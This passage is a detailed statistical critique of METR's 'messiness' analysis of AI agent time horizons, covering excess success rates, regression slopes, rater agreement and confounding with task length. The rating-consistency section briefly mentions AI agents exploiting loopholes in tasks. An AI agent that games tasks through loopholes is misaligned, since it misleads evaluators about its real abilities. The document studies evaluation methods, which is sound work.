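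*Agent psychometrics* (2026) describes a related model for coding benchmarks. It extends item response theory, an educational testing method that estimates people's ability and questions' difficulty from their answers. The model estimates each task's difficulty from features of the problem statement, the test cases, the reference solution and the state of the code, and each agent's ability from its language model and scaffold. These features improved the predictions. But they are long lists of numbers extracted from the task's files, so the model is better suited to predicting success than to showing whether a changing environment makes a task harder than a vague goal does.

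The score also loses information because raters have to answer yes or no. Under METR's definition, a task with a 21% chance of an irreversible mistake gets the same point as one with a 90% chance, while a task with a 19% chance gets none. A scale from 0 to 3 would separate these cases, and *Exploring the capabilities spike* suggests that graded factors might have revealed more than binary ones did. However, a finer scale would give raters more chances to disagree, and there would still be only 53 families for estimating sixteen weights.

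## Measuring the effect at a fixed task length

METR's suites contain too few pairs of tasks that take people equally long and differ only in messiness to compare directly. Kwa and colleagues instead used the curve they had fitted for each agent, which predicts its success rate from task length. Length does not explain the difference between an agent's predicted and actual success rates on a task, so they tested whether agents tend to do worse relative to this prediction on messier tasks.

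### Predicting success from length

The predictions come from the logistic model introduced earlier:

*p* = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>)

As before, *t* is the human task length, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and the slope *β* sets how steeply success falls with length. *p* is the predicted probability that the agent succeeds in one attempt at the task. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithms cancel and *p* is σ(0), or 0.5.

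The model is easier to work with in odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. A 50% chance means odds of 1, and an 80% chance means odds of 4. Each doubling of the task's length divides the odds of success by the same number. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, which applies the model to other benchmarks, puts the average slope on METR's own suite at roughly 0.6 per doubling. The odds therefore fall by a factor of *e*<sup>0.6</sup>, or about 1.8, whenever the length doubles. For an agent with a one-hour horizon, this gives the following predictions:

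| Human task length | Odds of success | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3.32 | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 1.82 | 65% |
| 1 hour | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 0.55 | 35% |
| 4 hours | 0.30 | 23% |
| 8 hours | 0.17 | 14% |

The figure of 0.6 is the slope per doubling of task length, which corresponds to logarithms to base 2. The formulas in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) use natural logarithms, for which the same slope would be about 0.87. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% time horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which matches a slope of 0.6 per doubling. If 0.6 were the slope for natural logarithms, the 80% horizon would be only a tenth of the 50% horizon.

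METR fits *h* and *β* separately for each agent by choosing the values that make the agent's results most probable. In mathematical terms, it maximises this sum over all tasks:

Σ *w*(*S* log *p* + (1 − *S*) log(1 − *p*))

Here *S* is the agent's observed success rate on a task and *w* is the weight that reduces the influence of large task families. The sum heavily penalises confident wrong predictions, so a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten the whole curve.

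Until March 2026, METR's code also penalised steep slopes, which METR now describes as a mistake. The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow, so predicted success rates were too low for short tasks and too high for long ones. The messiness analysis predates the correction. Because messier tasks tend to be longer, the error may have slightly exaggerated the measured effect of messiness.

Using one average slope for every agent is probably a reasonable simplification. When METR compared several ways of fitting the curves, a version with the same slope for all models best predicted results on task families left out of the fit.

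Kwa and colleagues set each task's difficulty in advance as the logarithm of the time it takes humans, so they could look for reasons why agents do better or worse than that time suggests. Ordinary item response theory would be less suitable for studying messiness because it estimates difficulty from the results. If agents did badly on a messy task, the task would get a high difficulty rating, leaving little for messiness to explain.

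### The excess success rate

For the messiness analysis, the excess success rate is a subtraction:

excess success rate = observed success rate − predicted success rate

A positive value means that agents do better on the task than its length suggests, and a negative value means that they do worse.

The folder-search task described earlier has enough published figures for a worked example. People needed 24 minutes for the original version and o1 succeeded in 34% of runs. o1's 50% time horizon was about 39 minutes. Using the average slope of 0.6, since the paper's text doesn't give o1's own slope, the calculation has four steps:

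1. The task is shorter than o1's horizon by log<sub>2</sub>(39/24), or 0.70 doublings.
2. Multiplying by the slope gives 0.70 × 0.6 = 0.42.
3. The predicted success rate is σ(0.42), or 60%.
4. The excess success rate is 34% − 60%, or −26 percentage points.

So o1 did much worse on this task than predicted from the task's length. On the version with meaningless file names, which took people 53 minutes, o1 succeeded in 50% of runs. The predicted rate is 43%, so o1's excess success rate was about +7 points.

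The excess rate therefore rose by 33 points between the two versions, although o1's success rate rose by only 16. The other 17 points came from a drop in the predicted success rate, because people took longer on the second version. If a complication slows people down enough that the predicted rate falls as much as the agents' actual rate, the excess rate doesn't change.

GPT-5's results on two-hour tasks showed that a prediction from length can be far off for an individual task. Large positive and negative excess rates are therefore normal, and the useful question is whether they follow a pattern.

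Kwa and colleagues combined the results of several models into one excess success rate per task and plotted it against the task's messiness score. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* similarly compared each of four newer models with its own curve, then averaged the differences.

### The result on HCAST

The regression fits the straight line described earlier, written here with a plus sign so that a harmful effect gives a negative slope:

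excess success rate = *a* + *b* × *M*

Here *a* is the line's height at a messiness score of zero. For HCAST tasks, Kwa and colleagues report *b* = −0.081 and *R*² = 0.251. They describe this as mean success rates falling by roughly 8.1% for each additional point of messiness. They say the straight line is an approximation meant to give an intuitive sense of the effect's size. They also rated the seven RE-Bench tasks, but they report this result for HCAST.

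Suppose that, of the two half-hour tasks compared earlier, the data-conversion task scores 2 and the hidden-function task scores 5, which are both plausible under the definitions. The line then predicts a success rate about 24 percentage points lower on the hidden-function task. If agents succeeded in 60% of runs on the data-conversion task, we would expect them to succeed in about 36% on the hidden-function task.

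The slope of 8.1 points per factor describes differences between tasks. METR fitted the length-based curves to tasks that were already somewhat messy, so the predictions include a typical amount of messiness, and subtracting 8.1 points for every factor a task has would count that messiness twice. If the excess success rate averages about zero on HCAST, the line crosses zero near the average score of 3.2. The success rate on a task with three factors would then be about what its length predicts. It would be about 26 points higher than predicted on a task with no factors and about 39 points lower on a task with eight.

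#### What an *R*² of a quarter means

*R*² is the share of the variation between tasks that the line accounts for. The messiness score accounts for about a quarter of the variation in excess success, which corresponds to a correlation of −0.50. The rest is due to other things, including chance.

Predicting each task's excess success rate with the messiness score makes the typical error only about 13% smaller than predicting it without the score, since √(1 − 0.251) is 0.87. The reduction is less than a quarter because *R*² measures variation in squared units.

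If messiness scores have a standard deviation of 2, the slope and *R*² imply that excess success rates have a standard deviation of roughly 32 percentage points. The standard deviation around the fitted line is still about 28 points, so two tasks with the same length and messiness score could easily have success rates 30 or 40 points apart.

This quarter is a share of the variation left after accounting for length, so it can't be added to the 80% that length explains. A difference of 8 points per factor is large over a range of several factors, even if *R*² is modest because individual tasks are scattered widely around the line.

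#### Models and uncertainty

The paper has HCAST results for models from GPT-3 to o3. GPT-3 completed none of the tasks, GPT-3.5 about 1%, the earliest GPT-4 tested 23%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 58% and o3 65%. Kwa and colleagues do not say which of the models they used for the messiness regression.

The researchers probably did not rerun the regression when they added o3 and o4-mini to the paper. The slope and *R*² are the same as in an earlier version without those models, even though the average correlation between models' excess success rates changed from 0.40 to 0.38. If they did not rerun it, the most recent model it covers is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025.

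Including the weakest models in the average would also make the slope look flatter than it is for models that can do some of the tasks. GPT-3, for example, had no successes on HCAST, and its curve predicts almost none, so its excess success rate is close to zero on both tidy and messy tasks.

The paper gives no confidence interval or standard error for the slope, but the published figures allow a rough estimate. If the 97 tasks were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 5 to 11 percentage points per factor. Tasks in the same family are not independent, and treating the 46 families as the units widens the interval to about 4 to 12 points. Chance in the selection of tasks is therefore unlikely to explain the whole relationship. These intervals do not account for biases in the ratings or the predictions.

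### Percentage points or a proportion?

Kwa and colleagues define the excess success rate in two incompatible ways. The caption of the messiness plot defines it as the observed rate minus the predicted rate. An appendix on correlations between agents divides that difference by the predicted rate:

relative excess = (observed − predicted) / predicted

"8.1%" could mean 8.1 percentage points or 8.1% of the predicted success rate. The two are similar for tasks that agents nearly always complete but very different for hard tasks. The table shows the expected success rate on a task that is one or three points messier than another task of the same length. The first column gives the success rate on the tidier task, assuming it matches the prediction from length.

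| Tidier task | One point messier, as a difference | One point messier, as a proportion | Three points messier, as a difference | Three points messier, as a proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 71.9% | 73.5% | 55.7% | 60.6% |
| 50% | 41.9% | 46.0% | 25.7% | 37.9% |
| 20% | 11.9% | 18.4% | Below zero | 15.1% |

The difference is the more likely meaning because that definition accompanies the plot and fits the description of the slope as a reduction in mean success rates.

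The spread of the excess success rate also suggests that it is the observed rate minus the predicted rate, rather than that difference divided by the predicted rate. With a standard deviation of 2 for messiness, the published slope and *R*² imply a standard deviation of about 0.32 for the excess success rate, which is plausible for a simple difference. Relative excess would probably vary much more, because total failure always counts as −1, while an agent that succeeds half the time on a task with a predicted rate of 5% gets +9. HCAST has many long tasks on which such extreme values could occur.

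The rest of this section therefore uses a slope of 8.1 percentage points per factor unless otherwise stated. The impossible value in the table shows that this slope can't hold for every task. For example, if a task's predicted success rate is 5%, messiness can lower it by at most 5 points.

### The penalty as extra task length

A loss of 8.1 points is hard to relate to a time horizon measured in minutes or hours, but the logistic model can convert it into the increase in task length that would lower the success rate by the same amount. Kwa and colleagues do not make this conversion. The figures below are calculated from their slope and the average *β* of 0.6 per doubling.

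For a task at the agent's 50% time horizon, one additional point of messiness lowers the expected success rate from 50% to 41.9%. The odds of success fall from 1 to 0.419/0.581, or 0.72, which lowers their natural logarithm by 0.327. Each doubling of task length lowers the logarithm by 0.6, so one point of messiness has the same effect as 0.327/0.6, or 0.54, doublings, which would make the task 2<sup>0.54</sup> ≈ 1.5 times as long.

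Three additional points of messiness lower the success rate from 50% to 25.7%. By the same calculation, this is equivalent to 1.77 doublings of task length, or a task about 3.4 times as long. An agent with a one-hour horizon effectively has a horizon of about 41 minutes on tasks one point messier and about 18 minutes on tasks three points messier.

If the 8.1% is a proportion of the predicted success rate, the equivalent increases in task length are smaller. One point of messiness would have the same effect as making a task at the horizon about 1.2 times as long, and three points the same effect as making it about 1.8 times as long.

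These multipliers apply only near a 50% success rate. The regression subtracts the same 8.1 percentage points at every task length, but the logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Near the ends, it takes a larger increase in length to lower the success rate by that much.

| Success rate before | Success rate after one more point | Equivalent increase in length |
|---|---|---|
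| 90% | 81.9% | 2.2 times |
| 80% | 71.9% | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 41.9% | 1.5 times |
| 20% | 11.9% | 2.0 times |
| 10% | 1.9% | 7.5 times |

The 7.5 in the last row is mostly an artefact of extending a straight line to where success can hardly fall any further, so it isn't evidence that messiness matters more on very hard tasks. Below a success rate of 8.1%, there is no equivalent length.

The conversion also depends on the slope *β*, because the less an agent's success varies with task length, the more extra length it takes to match a given loss from messiness. With a slope of 1, the same fall from 50% to 41.9% would match the effect of making the task 1.25 times as long, compared with about 2.5 times as long with a slope of 0.25. METR considers human time too weak a predictor for time horizons to mean much if more than half of the models on a benchmark have a slope below 0.25.

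Including messiness in the logistic model, as described earlier, would avoid the conversion and keep predicted success rates above zero. In its March 2026 comparison of modelling choices, METR called it reasonable to let a task's difficulty for AI differ from the time it takes humans, for example because of messiness, but said it had not been able to try this.

### Difficulty that models share

Messiness could explain the departures from the curves only if they were not just due to chance. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.38 between models' excess success rates, which is evidence that the departures were not just due to chance.

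The correlation between models' raw success rates is higher, at 0.71, in large part because nearly all models do well on short tasks and badly on long ones. Controlling for length roughly halves the correlation, and the rest reflects other causes of difficulty that the models share.

A correlation of 0.38 is moderate, and means that one model's excess success accounts for only about 14% of the variation in another's. The correlation is somewhat lower than it would be with unlimited runs, because chance affects the measured success rates. If an agent has a 50% chance of success on a task, its observed rate over eight runs will typically be off by about 18 percentage points.

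The researchers calculated this correlation from relative excess, which is the difference between the observed and predicted success rates divided by the predicted rate. Long tasks therefore have a lot of influence, because an unexpected success on a task with a very low predicted rate produces a very large value. A correlation based on the difference alone could be higher or lower.

Because difficulty is shared across models, the choice of tasks affects all their time horizons together. If a suite contains tasks that are unusually hard for agents, every horizon comes out shorter. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the trend across models than in any single model's horizon. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) similarly says that the error bars are a bit narrower for comparisons between models than for individual estimates.

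The errors in human times that contribute to this shared difficulty can be large. METR estimates that 80% of individual baseliner attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. Suppose a task takes an hour, but the only successful baseliner finished it in 20 minutes. An agent with a one-hour horizon has a 50% chance of success, but the model predicts 72% based on the 20-minute time, so the agent's excess success rate is −22 points.

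Messiness might explain roughly 0.11 of the 0.38 correlation between two models' excess success rates. This estimate assumes that the regression used the average of ten models and that every pair had this correlation. An *R*² of 0.251 for the average would then imply a correlation of about −0.33 between messiness and a single model's excess success. Two models related only through messiness would have a correlation of 0.33 × 0.33, or about 0.11. The remaining 0.27 or so would come from errors in the human times and from task properties that the messiness score does not capture. These figures are approximate because the calculation mixes the two definitions of excess success.

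## How consistently tasks can be rated

The slope of 8.1 percentage points per factor depends on labels that Kwa and colleagues collected from two internal contractors and one researcher, and other people might have labeled the tasks differently. Kwa and colleagues don't report inter-rater agreement, which is how often independent raters give the same task the same label. They also don't say how they settled disagreements or whether all three people rated every task.

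Those details matter because raters differ in strictness. Suppose the three split the tasks between them, and one says yes 5 percentage points more often than the others on each of the sixteen factors. That person's tasks would score 0.8 points higher on average than if another rater had scored them. At the published slope, 0.8 points corresponds to about 6 percentage points in success. If all three instead rated every task and averaged their answers, that person would raise every score by about the same amount and leave the slope almost unchanged.

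### What METR has released

Anyone with each rater's separate labels could calculate how well the raters agreed. In the first version of their paper, Kwa and colleagues said that code to reproduce their figures was in a public repository, eval-analysis-public. Those figures include the messiness plot, so a reader might expect to find at least the total scores there. In a later version, they offered only code and data for "some of the core figures", and code for other individual figures if a reviewer asks.

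In January 2026 METR announced that the repository had data on both the original task suite and the enlarged one. METR's page of current estimates links to the analysis code and raw data, but mentions messiness only as a past finding. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes data on the source of each human time and how private each task is, but not messiness labels. It is unclear from these descriptions whether the repository includes the labels, and none of them gives a figure for how closely raters agreed.

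The final labels alone would allow a rougher check, because tasks in the same family should usually get similar labels. For example, a three-by-three crossword and a five-by-five crossword should match on nearly every factor. The HCAST contributor found a problem in METR's time estimates by comparing two versions of the contributor's own task. The data gave 18 hours for the easy version and 10 hours for the hard version.

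### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters can agree on most tasks simply because a factor is rare and both usually answer no. Cohen's kappa is a standard measure that corrects for this:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of tasks on which the raters agree, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each rater gave as many yes answers as before but assigned them to tasks at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

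Suppose each rater marks a factor present in 10% of tasks, and they agree on 88% of tasks. By chance, both would answer yes on 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, and both would answer no on 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.33. For 100 tasks, the labels look like this:

| | Second rater: present | Second rater: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: present | 4 | 6 | 10 |
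| First rater: absent | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Most of the agreement comes from the 84 tasks where neither rater marked the factor present. When one rater marks it present, the other agrees only four times in ten.

The same 88% agreement would show much more consistency if the factor were common. Kappa would be 0.76 if each rater marked the factor present in half the tasks. If each marked it in only 6% of tasks, 88% agreement would mean that they never marked the same task.

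This matters for METR's list because the average score of 3.2 means that a factor is present in only a fifth of tasks on average, and some factors are surely much rarer. Suppose two raters each find an exploiting adversary in five of the 104 tasks. Kappa is 0.79 if four of their five tasks are the same, 0.58 if three are, and 0.37 if two are, although raw agreement never falls below 94%. A single task can move kappa by about 0.2, so even a published kappa for such a factor would be very imprecise. If neither rater ever marks a factor such as self-improvement, they agree on every task, but kappa is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero.

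A table like the one above for each factor would therefore be much more useful than one overall percentage for all sixteen. With three raters, a researcher could average kappa over the three pairs or use Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters.

### Where raters have to use judgement

Raters can settle some labels mostly by looking at the task's files, such as whether the agent can check its score, whether its queries are capped and whether an opposing program is present. Other labels depend on words with no defined threshold. "Significant" or "significantly" appears in the definitions of a dynamic environment, difficult counterfactuals, a non-explicit scoring description and a novel situation. One rater might call a change in the environment significant if it affects a tenth of the work, while another might do so only if it could decide the outcome.

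Implicit generalizability requires a loophole that is "saliently possible" to use, and what is salient depends on the rater. Someone who has spent months reading transcripts of agents exploiting loopholes will notice ways to cheat that a newcomer misses. The rater also has to decide whether the task has an implicit purpose and, if so, what it is.

Irreversible mistake availability may be the hardest factor to apply consistently, even though it has an exact threshold of 20%. If one rater estimates a 15% chance that the imagined 20th-percentile person would make a permanent mistake and another estimates 25%, they give the task opposite labels even though they nearly agree about it. METR could reduce this problem by asking raters to write down their estimates.

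The table groups the factors by how much their wording seems to leave to the rater's judgment. This grouping is an interpretation of the definitions, and measured agreement between raters might produce a different order.

| How a rater would mostly decide | Factors |
|---|---|
| Inspecting the task's files | Resource limited; not purely automatic scoring; suboptimal behaviour exploited; no provided verification mechanisms; self-improvement required |
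| Inspecting the files, then judging what the agent needs to do | Not easily resettable; dynamic environment; real-time coordination; self-modification required; information seeking required |
| Judging purpose, importance or probability | Real life source; irreversible mistake availability; difficult counterfactuals; implicit generalizability required; non-explicit scoring description; novel situation |

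Raters also need to know the tasks well. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* used a language model as the rater, and its author had trouble spot-checking the ratings because some factors were vaguely specified and the author did not understand some tasks in enough detail to judge them.

Good agreement wouldn't prove that the labels are right. If all three raters literally followed the apparently reversed conditions for "not purely automatic scoring", they could agree on every task and give the point to exactly the wrong ones. If only one of them did so, a very low kappa would reveal the problem.

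### From single labels to total scores

The regression uses the total score, so the reliability of the total matters most. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between tasks rather than rating error. The correlation between two raters' total scores estimates it if the raters are equally accurate and their errors are independent.

A total can be more reliable than the labels that go into it, because some errors cancel. Suppose every factor is present in 20% of tasks, each has a kappa of 0.5, and the total has a standard deviation of 2, as assumed earlier. The reliability then follows in three steps:

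1. Each label has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, so the sixteen labels contribute 2.56. The total has a variance of 4, and the other 1.44 comes from factors that tend to occur together.
2. A kappa of 0.5 means that half of each label's own variance is error, which makes 1.28 in all.
3. The remaining variance is 4 − 1.28, or 2.72, and the reliability is 2.72/4, or 0.68.

If every factor had a kappa of 0.33, as in the rare-factor example, the reliability of the total would be 0.57. Averaging scores from several raters would raise it. For *k* raters with individual reliability *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average as *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), so averaging three raters at 0.57 would give 0.80. It therefore matters whether METR's three raters all scored the same tasks.

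These calculations assume that a rater's errors on different factors are independent, which is optimistic because the factors overlap so much. For example, a rater who doesn't notice that the "blackbox" task deducts marks for queries would probably miss the limited resource, the difficulty of resetting and the likely irreversible mistake, making the messiness rating three points too low.

Even careful raters could differ by several points. Within the ranges worked out earlier, one rater might give both the data-conversion task and the hidden-function task a 4, while another gives them a 1 and a 6 respectively. The published slope would predict equal success rates from the first rater's scores and a gap of about 40 percentage points from the second rater's.

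### How random error flattens the slope

Random rating error makes messiness look less important than it is. Suppose each measured score *M* is the sum of *T*, the average score the task would get from a very large number of raters, and a random error *e*. The regression then finds a slope that is too close to zero:

measured slope = true slope × *λ*, where *λ* = Var(*T*) / (Var(*T*) + Var(*e*))

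*λ* is the reliability of the total score. Raters tend to have overrated the tasks with very high measured scores and underrated those with very low ones. Agents therefore do better on the high-scoring tasks, and worse on the low-scoring ones, than you would expect from the scores, which flattens the line relating success to measured score.

To undo this, we can divide the measured slope by the reliability. At a reliability of 0.7, the published slope of −0.081 implies a true slope of −0.081/0.7, or about −0.116, a drop of 11.6 percentage points per factor. The share of variation that messiness explains rises in the same proportion.

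| Reliability of the score | Implied true slope | Implied *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no rating error) | −0.081 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | −0.090 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | −0.101 | 0.31 |
| 0.7 | −0.116 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | −0.162 | 0.50 |

The correction doesn't strengthen the evidence for an association, because it increases the slope and its margin of error in the same proportion. At a reliability of 0.7, the rough 95% interval of 4 to 12 points per factor from the previous section becomes about 6 to 17. The reliability would also be uncertain. If two people rated all 104 tasks and their totals correlated at 0.70, the 95% interval for that correlation would be about 0.59 to 0.79, even if we ignore the similarity of tasks within a family. The corrected slope could then range from −0.10 to −0.14 before we allow for the uncertainty in the original slope.

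The uncorrected slope is the right one for predicting an agent's success on a new task that someone has rated once, with as much error as METR's raters. A high score on that task is partly error, and the uncorrected slope, which is flatter, already accounts for this. The corrected slope estimates how success would vary with the scores if raters made no random errors.

Rating error matters more for individual tasks than the regression suggests. With a standard deviation of 2 and a reliability of 0.7, the typical error is about 1.1 points, so a single score is uncertain by about two points either way. A task that scores 5 might well be no messier than one that scores 3. When researchers split the suite into messier and tidier halves, some tasks near the boundary will land in the wrong half, which makes the halves look more alike than they are.

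Rating errors shrink the estimates for single factors even more. In the earlier table of 100 tasks, suppose the second rater is always right and an analyst uses the first rater's labels. The factor is present in 4 of the 10 tasks the first rater marked (40%) and 6 of the other 90 (7%), a difference of only 33 percentage points. If the factor actually lowers success by 12 points, the analyst will measure a difference of about 4. This is another reason to doubt that sixteen separate weights could be estimated from METR's data.

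### A comparison from METR's pull requests

METR did measure agreement in a related case. In the experiment with issues from METR's own code base, Kwa and colleagues had contractors and maintainers score proposed code changes, known as pull requests, by hand. A score of 0 meant that the change was wrong and needed a fundamental rewrite, 0.25 that it needed minor changes before merging, 0.75 that it had only trivial flaws, and 1 that it was ready to merge. Contractors' scores correlated at 50–60%, and maintainers' scores at 88–91%.

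The contractors took an average of 8 minutes per solution, compared with 3.5 for the maintainers, so the difference wasn't due to the contractors working faster. The more likely explanation is that the maintainers knew what the code was for and what the project would accept.

This comparison measures agreement on the quality of solutions, not the properties of tasks, so it doesn't supply the missing agreement figure for messiness. It also covers only a handful of issues. Agents averaged zero or close to it on most of them, so there may have been few borderline solutions to disagree about. Correlations also don't reflect differences in strictness, since two scorers would correlate perfectly even if one always gave half the other's score.

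Still, METR's contractors could differ considerably when they scored pull requests on a short written scale, and two of the three messiness raters were contractors. Purely as an illustration, correcting the published slope for a reliability of 0.55 would change it to −0.147, while correcting for 0.9 would change it to −0.090. Labels for task properties could be more consistent than the contractors' scores, since many of the labels depend on facts in the task's files. They could also be less consistent, because labeling a task can require imagining a weak professional's first hour of work, which scoring a pull request does not.

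### When the correction goes wrong

Dividing by the reliability works only if the rating errors are unrelated to how agents performed. A rater who knows that every model failed a task may look harder for reasons and find an extra factor or two. This kind of error makes the slope steeper, so dividing by the reliability would enlarge an estimate that was already too big.

A modest amount of hindsight could have a large effect. Suppose messiness has no real connection with excess success, but raters add half a point for every 32 percentage points by which agents fall short of the prediction, and subtract points at the same rate when agents exceed it. With the standard deviations estimated earlier (2 for messiness and 32 percentage points for excess success), this alone would produce a slope of about −0.04, half the published figure.

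Kwa and colleagues don't say whether the raters knew the agents' results. They did take the precaution of having the paper's very short tasks written by people who hadn't yet seen any AI attempts. The contribution statement credits Megan Kinniment with both the messiness experiments and the excess success analysis, and with overseeing the creation of many HCAST tasks, but doesn't specify whether she was the researcher who rated the tasks. Someone with that background would understand the tasks unusually well, which should make the labels more accurate, but would find it hard to forget which ones the models had failed.

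High agreement wouldn't rule out hindsight, since raters who have seen the same results can make the same mistake. It wouldn't rule out other shared errors either. If all three raters tended to see long tasks as messier than they are, their scores would agree well, but part of the variation in those scores would reflect length, which the excess success rate already accounts for. This would flatten the slope, and a correction based on agreement wouldn't fix it.

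METR could address hindsight bias in the labels by having people who haven't seen any results rate new tasks before an agent attempts them, but the choice of factors would still be biased.

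## Does the correlation reflect messiness itself?

Even with perfectly consistent labels, agents could do worse on messier tasks for reasons other than messiness. The choice of factors, the adjustment for length, and errors in the human times can each make the published slope of −0.081 too steep or too shallow. Experiments that compare versions of the same task avoid most of these problems, but few exist.

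### Factors chosen because they looked hard

Kwa and colleagues warn that their messiness factors were "at least somewhat adversarially selected against current models", which may make the link between messiness and failure look stronger than it is.

Part of the problem is that the researchers tested the factors on the same tasks that had suggested them. For example, agents' failures on "blackbox" helped persuade the researchers that agents struggle without clear feedback. If the regression then includes "blackbox" as a messy task with poor results, it counts those same failures as evidence for that idea.

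An extreme example with invented numbers illustrates how large this bias could be. If METR had started with 40 candidate factors, none of which had any real effect, it could have kept the 16 that correlated with the worst results. With about 50 task families, the apparent effect of a factor present in half of them would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The 16 chosen factors would then seem to lower agents' success rates by about 8 points each, as much as the published slope. METR chose its factors by judgement and did nothing this crude. If its judgement had a correlation of only 0.3 with these chance results, the false slope would be about 2.4 points per factor.

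Selecting factors this way also ties the score to a particular generation of models. Kwa and colleagues expect adjustments for messiness to work less well for models released long before or long after their analysis. Models as weak as GPT-3 already fail the tasks, so messiness cannot lower their success rate, and newer models may have overcome the weaknesses that inspired the list of factors.

On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half, so the gap between them stayed about the same. But the failures that influenced the choice of messiness factors came from models of the same period. A better test would apply the existing labels to models released in 2026, whose failures nobody could have seen when choosing the factors.

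### Length removed from success but not from messiness

METR removed the effect of length from success but not from the messiness score, which still rises with length. This makes the slope too shallow.

To see why, suppose that success *S* depends on both messiness *M* and the logarithm of length, *L*:

*S* = *a* + *bM* + *cL* + error

Here *b* is the effect of one more factor at a fixed length. Split messiness into a part that follows length and a part *U* that is unrelated to it:

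*M* = *m* + *dL* + *U*

A regression of *S* on *L* alone has the slope *c* + *bd*, so it credits length with any effect of messiness that follows length. What remains of success is *bU* + error. Regressing this on the whole of *M* gives:

measured slope = *b* × Var(*U*) / Var(*M*) = *b*(1 − *r*²)

*r*² is the share of the variation in messiness that length explains. If length explains a quarter of it, the measured slope is a quarter smaller than the true slope. Dividing by 1 − *r*² corrects both the slope and the share of the remaining variation that messiness explains.

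| Share of messiness explained by length | Implied slope | Implied *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.081 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | −0.090 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | −0.108 | 0.33 |
| 0.40 | −0.135 | 0.42 |

Kwa and colleagues report that messiness and length are correlated but give no figure, so it is unclear which row applies. The formula is also only approximate here because it assumes straight lines, whereas METR predicted success with logistic curves fitted partly to very short tasks that have no messiness ratings. A regression that included both length and messiness would avoid the problem without new data.

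Rating error also flattens the slope, and the two corrections compound. With a reliability of 0.7 and a quarter of the measured variation in messiness explained by length, the divisor is 0.7 − 0.25, or 0.45, and the implied slope is −0.18. At that slope, three extra factors would take an agent from a 50% success rate to below zero, which is impossible and a good reason not to combine corrections based on guessed values.

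### The shape of the length curve

METR's predictions assume that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for agents by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's enlarged suite of 228 tasks, using results from 26 AI models. They replaced the logarithm of length with a flexible curve *f* that could bend but never fall:

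log-odds of success = *α* − *β* *f*(log<sub>2</sub> *t*)

Here *α* is a model's ability, *t* is the human task length, and *f* converts human time into difficulty for AI. All models share the same *f* and slope *β*. A second version also gives each task its own difficulty, part of which it shares with the other tasks in its family.

Nguyen and Fithian left out a fifth of the task families at a time and predicted the results on them. On average, both versions beat the straight-line assumption on all twelve accuracy measures. The fitted curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people much longer are hardly any more difficult for AI.

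This could badly distort the excess success rate. For an agent with a time horizon of 8 minutes and the average slope of 0.6 per doubling, METR's method predicts a success rate of 77% on 2-minute tasks and 24% on 30-minute tasks. If both are equally hard and the agent succeeds half the time on each, its excess success rate is −27 points on the short tasks and +26 points on the longer ones, regardless of messiness. Since longer tasks tend to be messier, the error inflates the excess success rate on messy tasks and flattens its slope against messiness.

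Beyond 30 minutes the error probably has the opposite effect. A straight line fitted through a curve with a flat middle rises too slowly at the ends, so it underestimates the difficulty of the longest tasks. Agents then do worse than predicted on tasks that also tend to be messy, which makes messiness look more harmful. This effect is smaller for an agent with an 8-minute horizon, because its predicted success on very long tasks is already close to zero. The flat stretch therefore probably makes messiness look less harmful for such agents, but the net effect on METR's regression depends on how the 97 tasks are spread and which models METR averaged.

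The problem mostly affects middling models of the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Several models in METR's 2025 paper were in this range, including Claude 3 Opus at about 6 minutes and GPT-4o at about 9. For the strongest models, Nguyen and Fithian's curves nearly match the straight-line version.

The way METR timed people may explain part of the flat stretch. METR staff watched 50 recordings of baseliners and found that, on many 5-to-15-minute tasks, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. The recorded time for such a task may depend as much on this overhead as on the difficulty of the work.

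#### Few tasks between one and four hours

For longer tasks, the problem is that there are few of them. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours. Six take more than two hours, and most of those are cybersecurity puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of the six, although it succeeded on about 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours. These failures lowered the curve fitted to the model's results so much that the curve underpredicted its success on tasks between 30 minutes and two hours.

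The critique's author suspects that Anthropic avoided training Claude on cybersecurity because of the risk of misuse. If so, the tasks' topic explains these failures better than their length or messiness does. The failures would make the messiness slope steeper if the six tasks happened to be messy and shallower if they happened to be tidy.

The critique points out that AI companies deliberately train their models in the fields HCAST covers. Automatically scored tasks with clear goals are the easiest to train on, so agents may do well on tidy tasks partly because they have practised on similar ones. In that case the correlation would be real, but it could shrink if companies started training on messier work.

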